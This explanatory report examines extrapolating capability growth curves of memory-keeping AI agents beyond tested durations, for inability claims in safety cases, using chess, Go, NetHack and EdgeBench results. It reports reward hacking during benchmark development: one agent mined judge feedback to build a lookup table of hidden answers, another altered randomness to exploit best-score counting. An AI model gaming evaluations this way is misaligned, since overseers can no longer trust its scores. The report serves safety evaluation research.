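# Extrapolating AI agent capability curves beyond the longest tested deployment

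## What is being extrapolated, and why does it matter?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads the state of a task, picks an action such as running a program or opening a file, receives the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and developers often leave those weights fixed while the product is in use. The agent's abilities can still change, because many agents now keep files from one task to the next, such as notes, records and bits of working code. An agent with a good set of files can do things that the same model could not do when first deployed.

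Developers can measure this growth for a few hours or days, while customers may run the agent for months. Extrapolating means fitting a curve to the measurements and using it to estimate a value for a later date that nobody has tested. The estimate matters most when it supports a safety promise that the agent will stay too weak to do some specified harm for as long as it is in use.

### How an agent improves while its model stays the same

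Board games give a clean case. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, built chess agents out of two parts, a fixed model and an inventory of saved material. The inventory holds written notes, which are the agent's persistent memory, along with strategies and Python tools, which make up its skill library. Every game starts in a fresh context, so nothing from earlier games carries over except the inventory. In their notation

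$$I_{t+1} = U_M(I_t, E_t)$$

where $I_t$ is the inventory at checkpoint $t$, $E_t$ is the evidence from the latest training games, and $U_M$ is the update that the model $M$ makes from the two. $M$ has no subscript $t$ because it never changes.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a chess agent loses several games by leaving a knight undefended. After a batch of 16 training games, the same model reads the game records and the feedback on move quality. It writes a short program that lists undefended pieces and a note to run it before each move. Both pass an automatic check and go into the inventory (*store*). In the next game the agent has no record of the lost knights, but it opens the note (*retrieve*) and runs the program on a new position (*reuse*). Some games later the program fails to list a knight whose only defender is pinned and cannot recapture, so the model rewrites the program to account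 for pins (*revise*).

Any of these steps can go wrong. Singh and colleagues sorted the agents' mistakes by whether no saved item covered the mistake, an item covered it but the agent didn't use it, or the agent used the item and still made the mistake. After the starting checkpoint, about 98% of chess moves had at least one relevant saved item, so a lack of relevant items was rarely the problem. Saved items often went unused by the agents that learned least.

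Repeated revision can produce large gains. In the harder of two chess settings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% at the start and averaged 73.3% over the last five of 20 rounds of revision, counting a draw as half a win. The starting score comes from only twelve games, so one more win would have raised it by about eight points, but a 36-point rise is hard to attribute to the small sample. Several other models in the same set-up barely changed, and a few got worse.

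### What an accumulation run measures

In an accumulation run, one agent works through many tasks or hours and keeps what it has stored from earlier work. Experimenters score the agent at intervals, using whatever it has stored by then. A warm-start test is an evaluation that begins from accumulated memory and skills. Even a careful test that begins with an empty store measures the agent only as it is on its first day.

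The score has to come from held-out tasks, whose content and results the agent never sees while it accumulates experience. Otherwise the agent can fill its notes with answers. For example, a chess agent that repeatedly meets the same engine from the same starting position could save one winning line and replay it, which would raise its score without making it better at chess. The scores must be hidden too, because an agent that sees them can keep whichever revisions happened to score well and drop the rest, gradually fitting its notes to the test. Singh and colleagues therefore kept both the held-out games and their scores from the model when it revised its inventory.

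They also ran two sorts of held-out game, one at the training level of difficulty and one against stronger opponents. Gains against the stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. In Go on a small board, for example, Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% at the training level and from 0% to 50% against stronger opponents. A growth figure therefore depends on the tasks used to measure it, and choosing those tasks is difficult for a safety claim. The agent will gather its experience from ordinary work, such as fixing code or answering mail, but the held-out tasks need to measure a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a network. The agent can improve faster or slower at the ordinary work than at the dangerous tasks.

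### From a run to a forecast

A growth curve is a formula fitted to an agent's score as a function of accumulated time, tasks, tokens or cost. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.) Singh and colleagues used cost, written $C$:

$$S(C) = S_0 + A\,\frac{C^h}{C^h + C_{50}^h}$$

Here $S_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the total rise, $C_{50}$ is the cost at which the agent has made half of that rise, and $h$ sets how steep the rise is. The curve approaches a ceiling of $S_0 + A$. It is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of cost, and curves of this type are called log-sigmoid.

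If $h = 1$ and $C_{50} = \$100$, a run that stopped after $300 would have covered 75% of the curve's rise. Estimating the value at $200, between two checkpoints that the experimenters scored, is interpolation. If the formula is a little wrong, the neighbouring scores limit the error. Estimating the value at $3,000 is extrapolation. The formula gives 97% of the rise there, but there are no scores past $300 to constrain it. Even the ceiling is an estimate, since the agent never got near it.

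When a fitted curve had not reached 90% of its rise by the end of a run, Singh and colleagues extended it to at most three times the final observed cost. If the 90% mark lay beyond that limit, they did not claim to know where the agent would level off. In the example above, the 90% mark falls at $900, exactly at the limit.

A safety claim built on such a curve usually has this form:

1. During an accumulation run of length *T*, the agent's score on held-out tasks stayed below a danger threshold.
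2. A growth curve fitted to that run stays below the threshold until month *M*.
3. Therefore the agent lacks the dangerous capability throughout a deployment that ends at month *M*.

Anyone with the test records can check the statement about the run. The statement about the curve is calculated from a chosen formula and adds no observations from after *T*. Suppose the threshold is 50 points, the agent had 30 when the run stopped, and the curve gives 41 at month six. The measured margin at the end of testing was 20 points, but the conclusion relies on a margin of nine points that comes from the formula.

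Reaching the conclusion from there requires two further premises, which are easy to leave unstated. The first is that whatever produced the growth during the run continues to produce it in the same way until month *M*, with no regime change such as a new tool, a retrieval failure, or a replacement of the model. The second is that an agent scoring below the threshold cannot do the dangerous thing. Both premises would matter for a commercial forecast too, but an error there would lose somebody money or disappoint a customer. In a safety claim, the serious error is underestimating capability, which happens if growth speeds up after testing ends.

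### Inability claims in safety cases

The argument above is part of a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it in a specific setting. The simplest claim to include in a safety case is inability, meaning that the system is safe because it cannot do the harm even with every safeguard removed. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes developers as relying primarily on inability arguments at the time. Since nobody wants to test directly whether a model can help build a weapon, developers use proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not do the real task either. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to cyberattacks. Its template uses failure on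 a suite of vulnerability-finding exercises as evidence that the system cannot find real-world vulnerabilities, on the explicit assumption that the exercises and test conditions are representative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar structure, in which the claim is divided into capability "red lines" and the developer offers evidence that the system crosses none of them.

The premise about time in Clymer and colleagues' standard argument is that systems which fail the proxy tasks at release will keep failing them throughout the deployment window, whatever they learn in that time and however anyone alters them. The deployment window is the period for which the safety case holds, and extending it would require a fresh assessment. Clymer and colleagues explain inability with the example of a robber who will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. The analogy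 suits a chatbot that starts every conversation from nothing. It is weaker for an agent that accumulates skills, because infants grow, and the safety case for such an agent needs an estimate of how fast its abilities will improve.

For that estimate, Clymer and colleagues suggest either continuous monitoring after release or forecasting, for example by extrapolating the relationship between training compute and capability, with a comfortable safety margin in both cases. The compute example does not work for agents with frozen weights, because their training compute stays fixed after release. A forecast based only on training compute would therefore be flat, whatever the agent had stored since then. Forecasting these agents' capability requires growth curves that take accumulated experience as their input.

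Developers can fix a model's version and retest after defined changes, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that persistent memory undermines both measures. An agent's behaviour can shift with its memory and accumulated operational state while the base model's version stays the same, so a retest triggered only by a new version may never happen.

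### How large the gap is

This matters largely because developers are building agents to run for longer than an afternoon and keep their files. In August 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was testing a "Persistent mode" for its coding agent Codex. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which quotes the report, the code contained instructions for the agent to keep working until a user puts it to sleep, create follow-up tasks for itself, and pursue them across sessions. The modes available at the time stopped after minutes or hours, and OpenAI had not yet released the new one.

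A month later OpenAI launched Dots, its biggest consumer bet according to Scribner's *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (2026). The Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), describes an agent that has its own cloud computer, can work 24 hours a day and learns continuously from feedback. In November Anthropic published *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for companies that want such agents in their own products. It lists memory as one of five basic components.

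The extrapolation ratio measures how far a claim about an agent like this goes beyond the evidence. It is the deployment length the claim covers divided by the length of the longest accumulation run. Six months of continuous work is about 4,380 hours. With a 72-hour run, the longest in ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), the ratio is about 61. With the 12-hour runs that make up most of that benchmark, it is 365. Singh and colleagues limited themselves to a ratio of 3, and they were only trying to predict when chess and Go players would stop improving.

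### Which clock to use

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption of continuous work. As Anthropic points out, an always-on agent is actually asleep most of the time. It wakes when an event arrives or a timer goes off, works for a while, saves what happened and goes back to sleep. Six calendar months might contain a few hundred hours of activity, spent on very many small errands or a handful of long projects.

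In a hypothetical but plausible case, a developer tests an agent in one 72-hour run on 60 fairly large tasks. A customer then uses it for six months, and each day it runs for two hours and finishes twelve small tasks. The price per token halves between the test and the deployment.

| Clock | Accumulation run | Six-month deployment | Extrapolation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar hours | 72 | 4,380 | 61 |
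| Tasks | 60 | 2,190 | 37 |
| Active hours | 72 | 365 | 5 |
| Tokens | 300 million | 900 million | 3 |
| Dollars | $600 | $900 | 1.5 |

All five ratios describe the same agent over the same six months. A developer who wanted the claim to look modest could quote the last row without making an arithmetic error.

Deployment length should ideally be measured by whatever causes capability to grow, but calendar time, task counts and token counts all track this imperfectly. Idle time adds no experience, so for an agent that is mostly idle, calendar time overstates the gap between the longest tested deployment and the one being extrapolated to. A task count gives a two-minute errand the same weight as a day-long project, though the project probably offers far more to learn from. Token counts measure effort, including effort that teaches the agent nothing.

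Another problem with using dollars is that prices change. Singh and colleagues chose dollars as the closest available proxy for compute cost, and they acknowledge that their efficiency estimates depend on what providers charge. Price changes also differ across kinds of work. According to Anthropic, going from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost per solved task by 78% on a benchmark of long coding tasks and by 40% on typical workloads.

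Whether agents are compared after equal numbers of revisions or after equal spending also changes which ones look fast. On a curve that combines chess, Go and Hex, Fable 5 reached the highest fitted level. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gained at a rate of 298 percentage points per $1,000 of learning cost, against 57 for Fable 5. (A rate above 100 is possible because the gains came from spending much less than $1,000.) The two comparisons could therefore lead people to different conclusions about which agent needs monitoring.

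An agent's total experience can also exceed the calendar figure. If ten copies of an agent work around the clock and write to one shared store, they accumulate 43,800 hours of experience in six months, about 608 times as much as in a 72-hour run.

A developer can fix the deployment window in advance, but customers decide how much of that time the agent is active. The agent in the table has a ratio of 5 in active hours, but another customer could keep the same product busy day and night, which would bring the ratio back to 61. A safety claim that covers both customers has to hold at the higher ratio.

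## What do measured growth curves look like so far?

Two studies from 2026 followed agents with frozen weights for long enough to plot growth curves. *EdgeBench* plots an agent's score by the hour as it works on one hard task for 12 hours or more. Singh and colleagues had agents play board games and a dungeon game in rounds, and scored them on new games after each round of learning. Every model's curve in *EdgeBench* rises smoothly, while many of the game curves stay flat or fall. Much of that difference comes from how the two studies score agents.

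### Twelve hours on one task

Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, built *EdgeBench* from 134 tasks chosen so that no current agent could reach the top score. The tasks cover scientific data analysis, large software changes, optimisation problems, office work in fields such as finance and law, computer-checked mathematical proofs, and games. Human experts spent an average of about 57 hours on each task.

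The agent works in a sealed container, where it can write code and run its own checks. It submits its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a list of faults. The agent then revises and resubmits. The evaluation software also scores the workspace at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result, so the record doesn't depend entirely on when the agent chooses to submit.

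Five models attempted all 134 tasks, with three separate 12-hour trials per task. Those trials alone come to about 24,000 hours of agent time if all of them run to the end, out of roughly 38,000 hours in the whole study. For each model, ByteDance Seed averaged the scores over all the tasks and fitted a log-sigmoid with three parameters:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

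Here $t$ is the time since the run began, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time when the curve reaches half the ceiling, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. The curve depends on time only through the ratio $t/t_{\text{mid}}$, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from six hours to twelve. This is why these curves look flat late in a run, even when they are still well below the ceiling.

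The fitted values also give the time at which a curve reaches 90% of its ceiling. Setting $S(t) = 0.9\,S_{\max}$ gives $(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta} = 1/9$, so $t_{90} = t_{\text{mid}} \cdot 9^{1/\beta}$. The last column below uses this formula with rounded parameters, so its figures are approximate.

| Model | Score at 2 h | Score at 6 h | Score at 12 h | $S_{\max}$ | $t_{\text{mid}}$ | $\beta$ | $t_{90}$ |
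|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 h | 0.93 | 8.5 h |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 h | 0.53 | 57 h |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 h | 0.49 | 105 h |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 h | 0.44 | 700 h |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 h | 0.93 | 9.5 h |

The curve fits very closely for every model, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for) of at least 0.997. This is limited evidence for the curve, because most of the variation comes from the steep climb in the first few hours, and an error of a point in the tail barely changes $R^2$. Several other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well.

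The ceilings are much less certain than the fit. GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, was almost 14 points behind Opus 4.8 at hour 12, yet it has the highest fitted ceiling of the five. If the fitted curves hold, GLM-5.1 would overtake Opus 4.8 after roughly two weeks of continuous work and stay ahead. That may happen, but nobody has run it for two weeks, and the prediction extrapolates from data that cover only 59% of the curve's supposed rise. *EdgeBench* cautions that the ceiling is "not necessarily" an absolute upper bound. It describes what the agent could reach over the period that the data cover, and a longer run may bring new parts of a task within reach.

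### How far ahead the forecasts went

ByteDance Seed tested whether the formula can predict later results by fitting each model's curve to the first 6.5 hours and comparing it with the actual results from then to hour 12. The typical error (root mean square) was below one point for all five models.

This is real evidence, but the test was fairly easy. The extrapolation ratio was only about 1.8, and the scores changed little over that stretch, so no sensible guess could have been very wrong. Assuming no improvement after hour 6 would have underestimated Opus 4.8's score at hour 12 by 3.2 points and missed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 2 points. The formula was more accurate than that.

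GPT-5.4's scores drifted furthest from their forecast. *EdgeBench* attributes this to the service that ran the model, which was interrupted much more often after the six-hour mark. No one could have predicted the interruptions from the first 6.5 hours of scores. ByteDance Seed left such faults in the measurements because they would also affect a customer's agent.

Longer runs covered fewer tasks because of limited resources. Four models ran for 28 hours on 80 tasks, and two models ran for 72 hours on 18 tasks. The log-sigmoid again fitted every average curve closely, with $R^2$ of at least 0.993. But these fits used the complete runs, so they show that the formula can describe three days of work, not that it can predict later results from earlier ones. A forecast of hour 72 from the first 12 hours, a ratio of 6, would have been stronger evidence about long deployments than any of the fits.

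### A score that cannot fall

The score in all these curves is the best so far. If $s(\tau)$ is the score of the work that the judge saw at time $\tau$, the curve plots

$$B(t) = \max_{\tau \le t} s(\tau)$$

The curve can never go down, so an agent that reaches 60 at hour three and then wrecks its own program stays at 60 on the chart.

Keeping the best result makes sense for many tasks, such as speeding up a program, where an engineer would keep the fastest version. It also suits some dangerous capabilities, since an attacker may need only one working exploit. But the best result is a poor measure of how well the agent usually performs. During the development of *EdgeBench*, one agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed a fixed random seed from its program after working out that more variable play gave it a better chance of a high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501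 and its average was 484. ByteDance Seed treated this as a fault in the task design and revised or excluded the affected tasks, but keeping the best of many attempts favours variable play wherever luck affects the result.

Counting this way can also make a curve rise when the agent has learned nothing general. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents share lessons from past tasks. In one test, the agents went three times through the same 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Once an agent answered a question correctly, the question counted as solved in every later pass. In those later passes, the agents could also look up lessons from their own graded attempts at the same question. The share solved rose from 56% to 68% and then 75%, against 52% for a single pass without memory.

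Under those rules, the score of an agent with no memory would also rise. If every question were equally hard for it, three independent attempts with a 52% chance each would solve 89% of them. The true figure would be lower, because the agent would almost always fail some questions and almost always solve others. Li and colleagues did not run three passes without memory, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the stored lessons. They acknowledge that the result does not show generalisation to unseen tasks.

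Their main test addresses that by freezing the store and giving the agents 301 questions that had not contributed to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 48.2% without memory and 52.2% with it. That is a gain of four points, compared with an 18-point rise from the first to the third of the repeated passes. Luna scored lower with each of the five competing memory systems than with no memory.

### Smooth on average, jagged on each task

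The log-sigmoid in *EdgeBench* describes an average over many tasks. ByteDance Seed fitted it first to a single task and then to averages of more tasks, up to 134, and the error shrank steadily. On a single task, the curve may stay flat for hours and then rise sharply.

One task asked the agent to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, using the original detector data. A GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions in 12 hours, but only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose from 42.8 on the first valid attempt to 67.0 at the end. Nearly a third of that rise came between hours four and five, after the agent found that its estimates of how the two black holes moved were lowering its total score. Before that, it had spent a while on changes to its signal processing that didn't help.

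This matters for safety claims because a danger threshold usually concerns one task or a small group of related ones, such as breaking into a well-defended network. If an agent went from 0 to 100 on one task out of 134, the average would rise by about 0.75 points, which is within the error that counted as a successful forecast above. The average could therefore stay on its predicted path even if the agent learned to do the task its developer was worried about.

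Averaging over a set of dangerous tasks would only partly fix this. A smooth curve fitted to 50 hacking exercises might describe the overall rate of progress well, but a developer could not use it to predict when the agent will solve any particular exercise, and some exercises matter far more than others.

### Finishing more of a task or getting better at it

A longer run gives an agent more chances to stumble on a good answer, so ByteDance Seed tested whether luck alone explained the growth. On each of 17 tasks, they compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six two-hour runs that each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best two-hour runs averaged 36.1.

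That rules out luck as the whole explanation, at least for this model on these tasks. But the continuous agent kept its half-finished work as well as whatever it had learned. Some of the benchmark's software tasks take thousands of lines of code, and an agent that starts over after two hours has to write them again. Having a program already half written accounts for some of the 6.9-point gap, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of any skill that would help on another project.

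Each run in *EdgeBench* covers one task, and nothing the agent stores carries over to the next, so no run tests whether the agent has become better at other tasks. The task is also not held out in the sense that a safety claim needs, because the judge that scores the work also gives the agent feedback on it. During development, one agent exploited this on a problem about fluid flowing past a cylinder. It made more than 400 submissions, used the reported errors to work out the hidden answers, and got a perfect score of 1.000 with a lookup table. The best attempt that used actual physics scored 0.165. ByteDance Seed fixed or dropped the tasks where they found such exploits and restricted the feedback on others, but they don't claim to have eliminated every exploit.

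Predicting a deployment from these curves assumes that an agent improves across months of different jobs in roughly the way it improves within a single job. That may be true, but the two processes are quite different. Within a job, the agent gets closer to a fixed goal and gradually runs out of things to fix, while across jobs the goal keeps changing and only general lessons and reusable tools remain useful.

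The curves also depend on the software around the model. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher at hour 2 and 4.4 points higher at hour 12 with a working context of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. GPT-5.4's average over 14 tasks rose from 26.1 to 31.8 when the software had it write down a goal at the start and keep that goal active, though it did worse on some tasks. A customer who changes settings like these will get a different curve from the one the developer measured.

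*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed doubles about every three months. This trend compares different models, so it isn't a growth rate within a deployment. ByteDance Seed measured how much each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. That gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An agent with frozen weights doesn't move along this trend. If its provider swaps in a newer model during a deployment, the old growth curve no longer applies, and the new one will probably be steeper.

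### Growth that carries over to new games

Singh and colleagues tested whether stored experience helps an agent in situations it hasn't met before, which the day-long tasks don't test. The agents worked as in the earlier knight example. Eight models played 20 rounds of chess. Smaller groups of models played 20 rounds each of Go on a 5×5 board and Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Six models played 40 rounds of NetHack, in which a single player explores a dungeon and sees only part of it.

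In NetHack, each round used ten new dungeons. The agent was scored on its first attempt at them, before it could learn from the results, rather than on separate held-out games.

Some of the gains were large. In the harder chess setting, Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%, averaged over the last five checkpoints, close behind Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%. In Hex, Sol rose from 40% to 77.5% against opponents as strong as those in training, and from 28.1% to 78.1% against stronger ones. Sol's larger gain against stronger opponents is unusual, since most gains shrank against them.

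In chess, the best agents improved mainly by using programs instead of playing by hand. Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks several moves ahead, and kept repairing it after losses. After one game reached the length limit, which counts as a loss, it changed the engine to value draws more as the limit got closer. Sol had an engine by the first checkpoint and was running saved tools on nearly every move by the third, but its scores didn't peak until the twelfth. Much of the growth in these runs came from building one big tool and debugging it.

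Some of the repairs only applied to exact positions. Sol kept a list of bad moves in specific chess positions, and two checkpoints after it added one of them, the same position came up in a held-out game and the engine avoided the mistake. Every chess game starts from the same position, so some of the measured gain in chess could come from remembering specific positions. NetHack is a better test of general improvement because every dungeon is new.

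Singh and colleagues also leave open how much of the improvement came from experience. After each round, the model used a lot of computation to analyse its games and rewrite its files. It might have written a decent chess engine with the same amount of computation and no games to learn from. They suggest a comparison run with equal computation and no feedback, which would serve the same purpose as the restarts in *EdgeBench*.

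### The same formula with dollars instead of hours

The cost curve that Singh and colleagues fitted, given earlier, looks different from the one for day-long tasks, but they are almost the same. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $C^h$ gives

$$S(C) = S_0 + A\,\frac{C^h}{C^h + C_{50}^h} = S_0 + \frac{A}{1 + (C_{50}/C)^h}$$

With $S_0 = 0$, this is the log-sigmoid above, with the total rise $A$ in place of $S_{\max}$, the half-rise cost $C_{50}$ in place of $t_{\text{mid}}$, and $h$ in place of $\beta$. Substituting $u = \ln(C/C_{50})$ turns the last fraction into $A/(1 + e^{-hu})$, the standard logistic curve with the logarithm of cost on the horizontal axis.

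The extra parameter $S_0$ sets the starting score, which can be above zero because an agent can win some games before it has stored anything. In the day-long tasks, the curve can start at zero because the agent has produced nothing yet. Including $S_0$ means fitting four parameters to the results of a fairly small number of games.

Two independent groups used the same curve shape, but this does not confirm a general law, because they chose it for different reasons and tested it very differently. ByteDance Seed compared it with alternatives and checked a forecast. Singh and colleagues needed a smooth summary to report how much an agent had gained per dollar by the time it levelled off. They note that the fit follows the overall rise and ignores individual setbacks.

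Neither set of fitted curves can show an agent getting worse, because the scores in one set cannot fall and the formula fitted to the other can only rise. In the second set, an agent whose fitted rise is too small gets a learning efficiency of zero. An agent whose scores fell can therefore end up with the same number as one whose scores never changed, so the raw scores are more informative here.

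### Flat lines, declines and one large jump

Some agents also failed to improve at games other than chess. Claude Opus 4.8 improved at Hex, but its win rate in Go fell from 40% at the start to between 10% and 25% over the last six checkpoints. It lost more games even though it became much better at using its saved material over the same period. It looked things up and applied them successfully move by move, which is usually a sign that an agent is learning well.

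By contrast, GPT-5.5 used its saved tools less over time in the harder chess setting. It used them on nearly every relevant move up to checkpoint 8, but on a third to a half from checkpoint 9 onwards, although the tools had not changed. It also kept adding rules against one opening mistake but continued to make it, because its program looked in a list of prepared opening moves before it checked the rules, and the bad move was on the list.

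GPT-5.6 Luna's notes did more obvious damage. The agent had been losing games by running out of model calls, so it wrote itself an instruction to play the first legal move listed without comparing options. By the last checkpoint, about 65% of its moves in the held-out games were the first on the list, up from below 20%, and one of these allowed its opponent to checkmate it on the next move.

A single edit can undo gains made over a long run. Claude Opus 5 had made good progress in Go, but at the final checkpoint it made an error in one of its tools and its score dropped sharply. Because the run ended there, nobody knows whether the agent would have found the error in the next round or left it in place for ten more.

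NetHack has the widest spread of results. The table gives average scores over the first three checkpoints and the last five.

| Model | Checkpoints 0–2 | Checkpoints 36–40 | Late score ÷ early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,019 | 5,831 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 | 1.0 |
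| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 | 0.6 |

Sol gained the most per dollar in the board games but lost ground here. A growth curve that rises on one kind of task can evidently fall on another, and a developer who had measured Sol only on board games would have had no reason to expect the decline. One of Sol's failures came from its route-finding program, which treated an open door as a wall. Sol decided that the level was sealed, went back upstairs, and finished the game with 119 points. Opus 5.5's program also got stuck at that door, but the agent found another way to walk through it and scored 15,718.

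Most of Opus 5.5's improvement came in a jump at checkpoint 10, when its average reached 9,015, more than four times its starting average. Three of the ten games supplied 69% of that total. In those games the agent followed a rule it had settled on early, to build up strength by killing monsters if it couldn't find a tool for digging deeper. Other notes helped too. At checkpoint 1 the agent had died after praying at the wrong time, because it typed the command directly and bypassed its own safety check. It then wrote a rule to pray only through the program that runs the check. In one game at checkpoint 10, the program allowed a prayer when the character was nearly dead, and the character recovered completely.

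After the jump, the scores varied without a clear trend, with averages between checkpoints 10 and 40 ranging from 3,518 to 16,689. Some of that variation is luck, because each checkpoint used ten new dungeons. On the fitted curve, the agent reaches 90% of its rise by checkpoint 11 and changes little after that. In game points, the whole fitted rise is about 4,350, while the best and worst later checkpoints differ by over 13,000. The curve gives a reasonable idea of the agent's average level but not of its upper limit, since the checkpoint that averaged 16,689 was far above it.

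The jump also shows that results can depend heavily on when a test stops, since a run that ended at checkpoint 9 would have missed it. The amount of stored material would have been a poor guide to which agent was about to improve. At checkpoint 10, Claude Opus 5 had three times as much tool code as Opus 5.5, and its average score was 1,919.

### Where the curves stop being informative

Because Singh and colleagues limited their projections to a factor of three, they reported no levelling-off point for GPT-5.5, which was still improving slowly on the combined board-game curve when its runs ended. They gave only its efficiency up to then. The factor of three is a convention, and a fairly cautious one for this subject, but it exceeds the ratio of 1.8 that ByteDance Seed tested. That test also used averages over 134 tasks, which are much smoother than the results of a few dozen games.

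The same rule would disqualify most of the fitted ceilings from the day-long tasks, since three times a 12-hour run is 36 hours. Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already reached 90% of their fitted ceilings by hour 12. GPT-5.5 would take about 57 hours to reach 90%, GPT-5.4 about 105 and GLM-5.1 about 700, so under the rule we couldn't say where those three level off.

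## Why can curves that fit the same data disagree months later?

All the ceilings for the day-long tasks come from fitting one formula, the log-sigmoid. Other formulas fit the same scores almost as well but level off at different scores or never level off. Even log-sigmoid curves that fit the same first twelve hours can have very different ceilings. A short run is therefore consistent with a wide range of scores at month six, and the forecast within that range depends on which formula the forecaster chooses.

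### How each formula ends

Four formulas come up repeatedly in work on learning curves. In each, $S$ is the score after $t$ hours.

- In an exponential approach to a ceiling, $S = S_{\max} - G e^{-\gamma t}$, the gap to the ceiling starts at $G$ and shrinks by the same fraction every hour.
- In a power law with a ceiling, $S = S_{\max} - D t^{-b}$, the gap shrinks by the same fraction each time the elapsed time doubles, so every further gain takes longer. Some authors use a power law without a ceiling, $S = a t^p$, which rises forever.
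- The log-sigmoid, $S = S_{\max}/(1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta})$, starts differently but ends like a power law with a ceiling. When $t$ is much larger than $t_{\text{mid}}$, the formula is close to $S_{\max} - S_{\max}(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}$.
- In a log-linear curve, $S = a + b \ln t$, every doubling of time adds the same number of points, and there is no ceiling.

Suppose an agent scores 40 at hour 6 and 50 at hour 12, and the ceiling is 60 in all three formulas that have one.

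| Formula | Hour 24 | Hour 72 | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential approach | 57.5 | 60.0 | 60 |
| Power law with a ceiling | 55.0 | 58.3 | 60 |
| Log-sigmoid | 55.6 | 58.9 | 60 |
| Log-linear | 60.0 | 75.8 | 135 |

The log-linear curve has to fail eventually on a scale that stops at 100, and in this example it passes 100 after 16 days. It can still describe the first few days fairly well. The other three curves agree at six months only because the example gives them the same ceiling. In practice the ceiling is estimated when each curve is fitted, and most of the disagreement between forecasts comes from differences in that estimate.

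The choice of curve also matters for real scores. GPT-5.5's average score in *EdgeBench* rose by 3.9 points between hour 6 and hour 12, one doubling of time. Six months is another 8.5 doublings away, by which point a log-linear continuation would reach about 82 and the fitted log-sigmoid about 59.

### Two log-sigmoids that agree for twelve hours

Even two log-sigmoid curves can fit the same data and disagree months later. In a constructed example, curve A has a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of 4 hours and an exponent of 0.6, while curve B has a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of 31.9 hours and an exponent of 0.434.

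| Time | Curve A | Curve B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18.2 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 hours | 30.0 | 28.9 | 1.1 |
| 8 hours | 36.1 | 35.4 | 0.7 |
| 12 hours | 39.5 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| 24 hours | 44.7 | 46.9 | 2.2 |
| 72 hours | 51.0 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Six months | 59.1 | 89.4 | 30.3 |

Between hour 1 and hour 12 the curves are never more than 1.2 points apart, even though by hour 12 A has covered 66% of its rise and B only 40%. B has a higher ceiling, but its later midpoint and gentler slope keep it close to A over this short stretch.

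If the danger threshold were 70 points, curve A would support a claim that the agent never reaches it, while curve B crosses it after about 225 hours, on the tenth day. A 72-hour run would probably be enough to tell these two curves apart, since they differ by almost eight points by then. It would not establish the agent's capability in month six, because another pair of curves can agree for 72 hours and separate afterwards.

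A very high $R^2$ helps little here because it mostly reflects the early climb. Suppose twelve hourly scores fell exactly on curve A. A log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of 31.3 hours and an exponent of 0.421 would match them with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and a typical error below 0.4 points. Its value at six months is 89. The main fits in *EdgeBench* are about as close, and curves that fit this closely can still differ by 30 points later on.

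With scores that clean, a careful analyst could still notice that the second curve runs slightly high at both ends and low in the middle. Noise in real scores can easily hide deviations of half a point.

### Four S-curves with nearly the same error

ByteDance Seed compared the log-sigmoid with three other S-curves and a log-linear curve, using the complete 12-, 28- and 72-hour runs. The errors below are root mean squares, in points on a 100-point scale. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $c$, $x_0$ and the other Greek letters are fitted values.

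| Formula | $S(t)$ | Error | Gap to the ceiling at late times |
|---|---|---|---|
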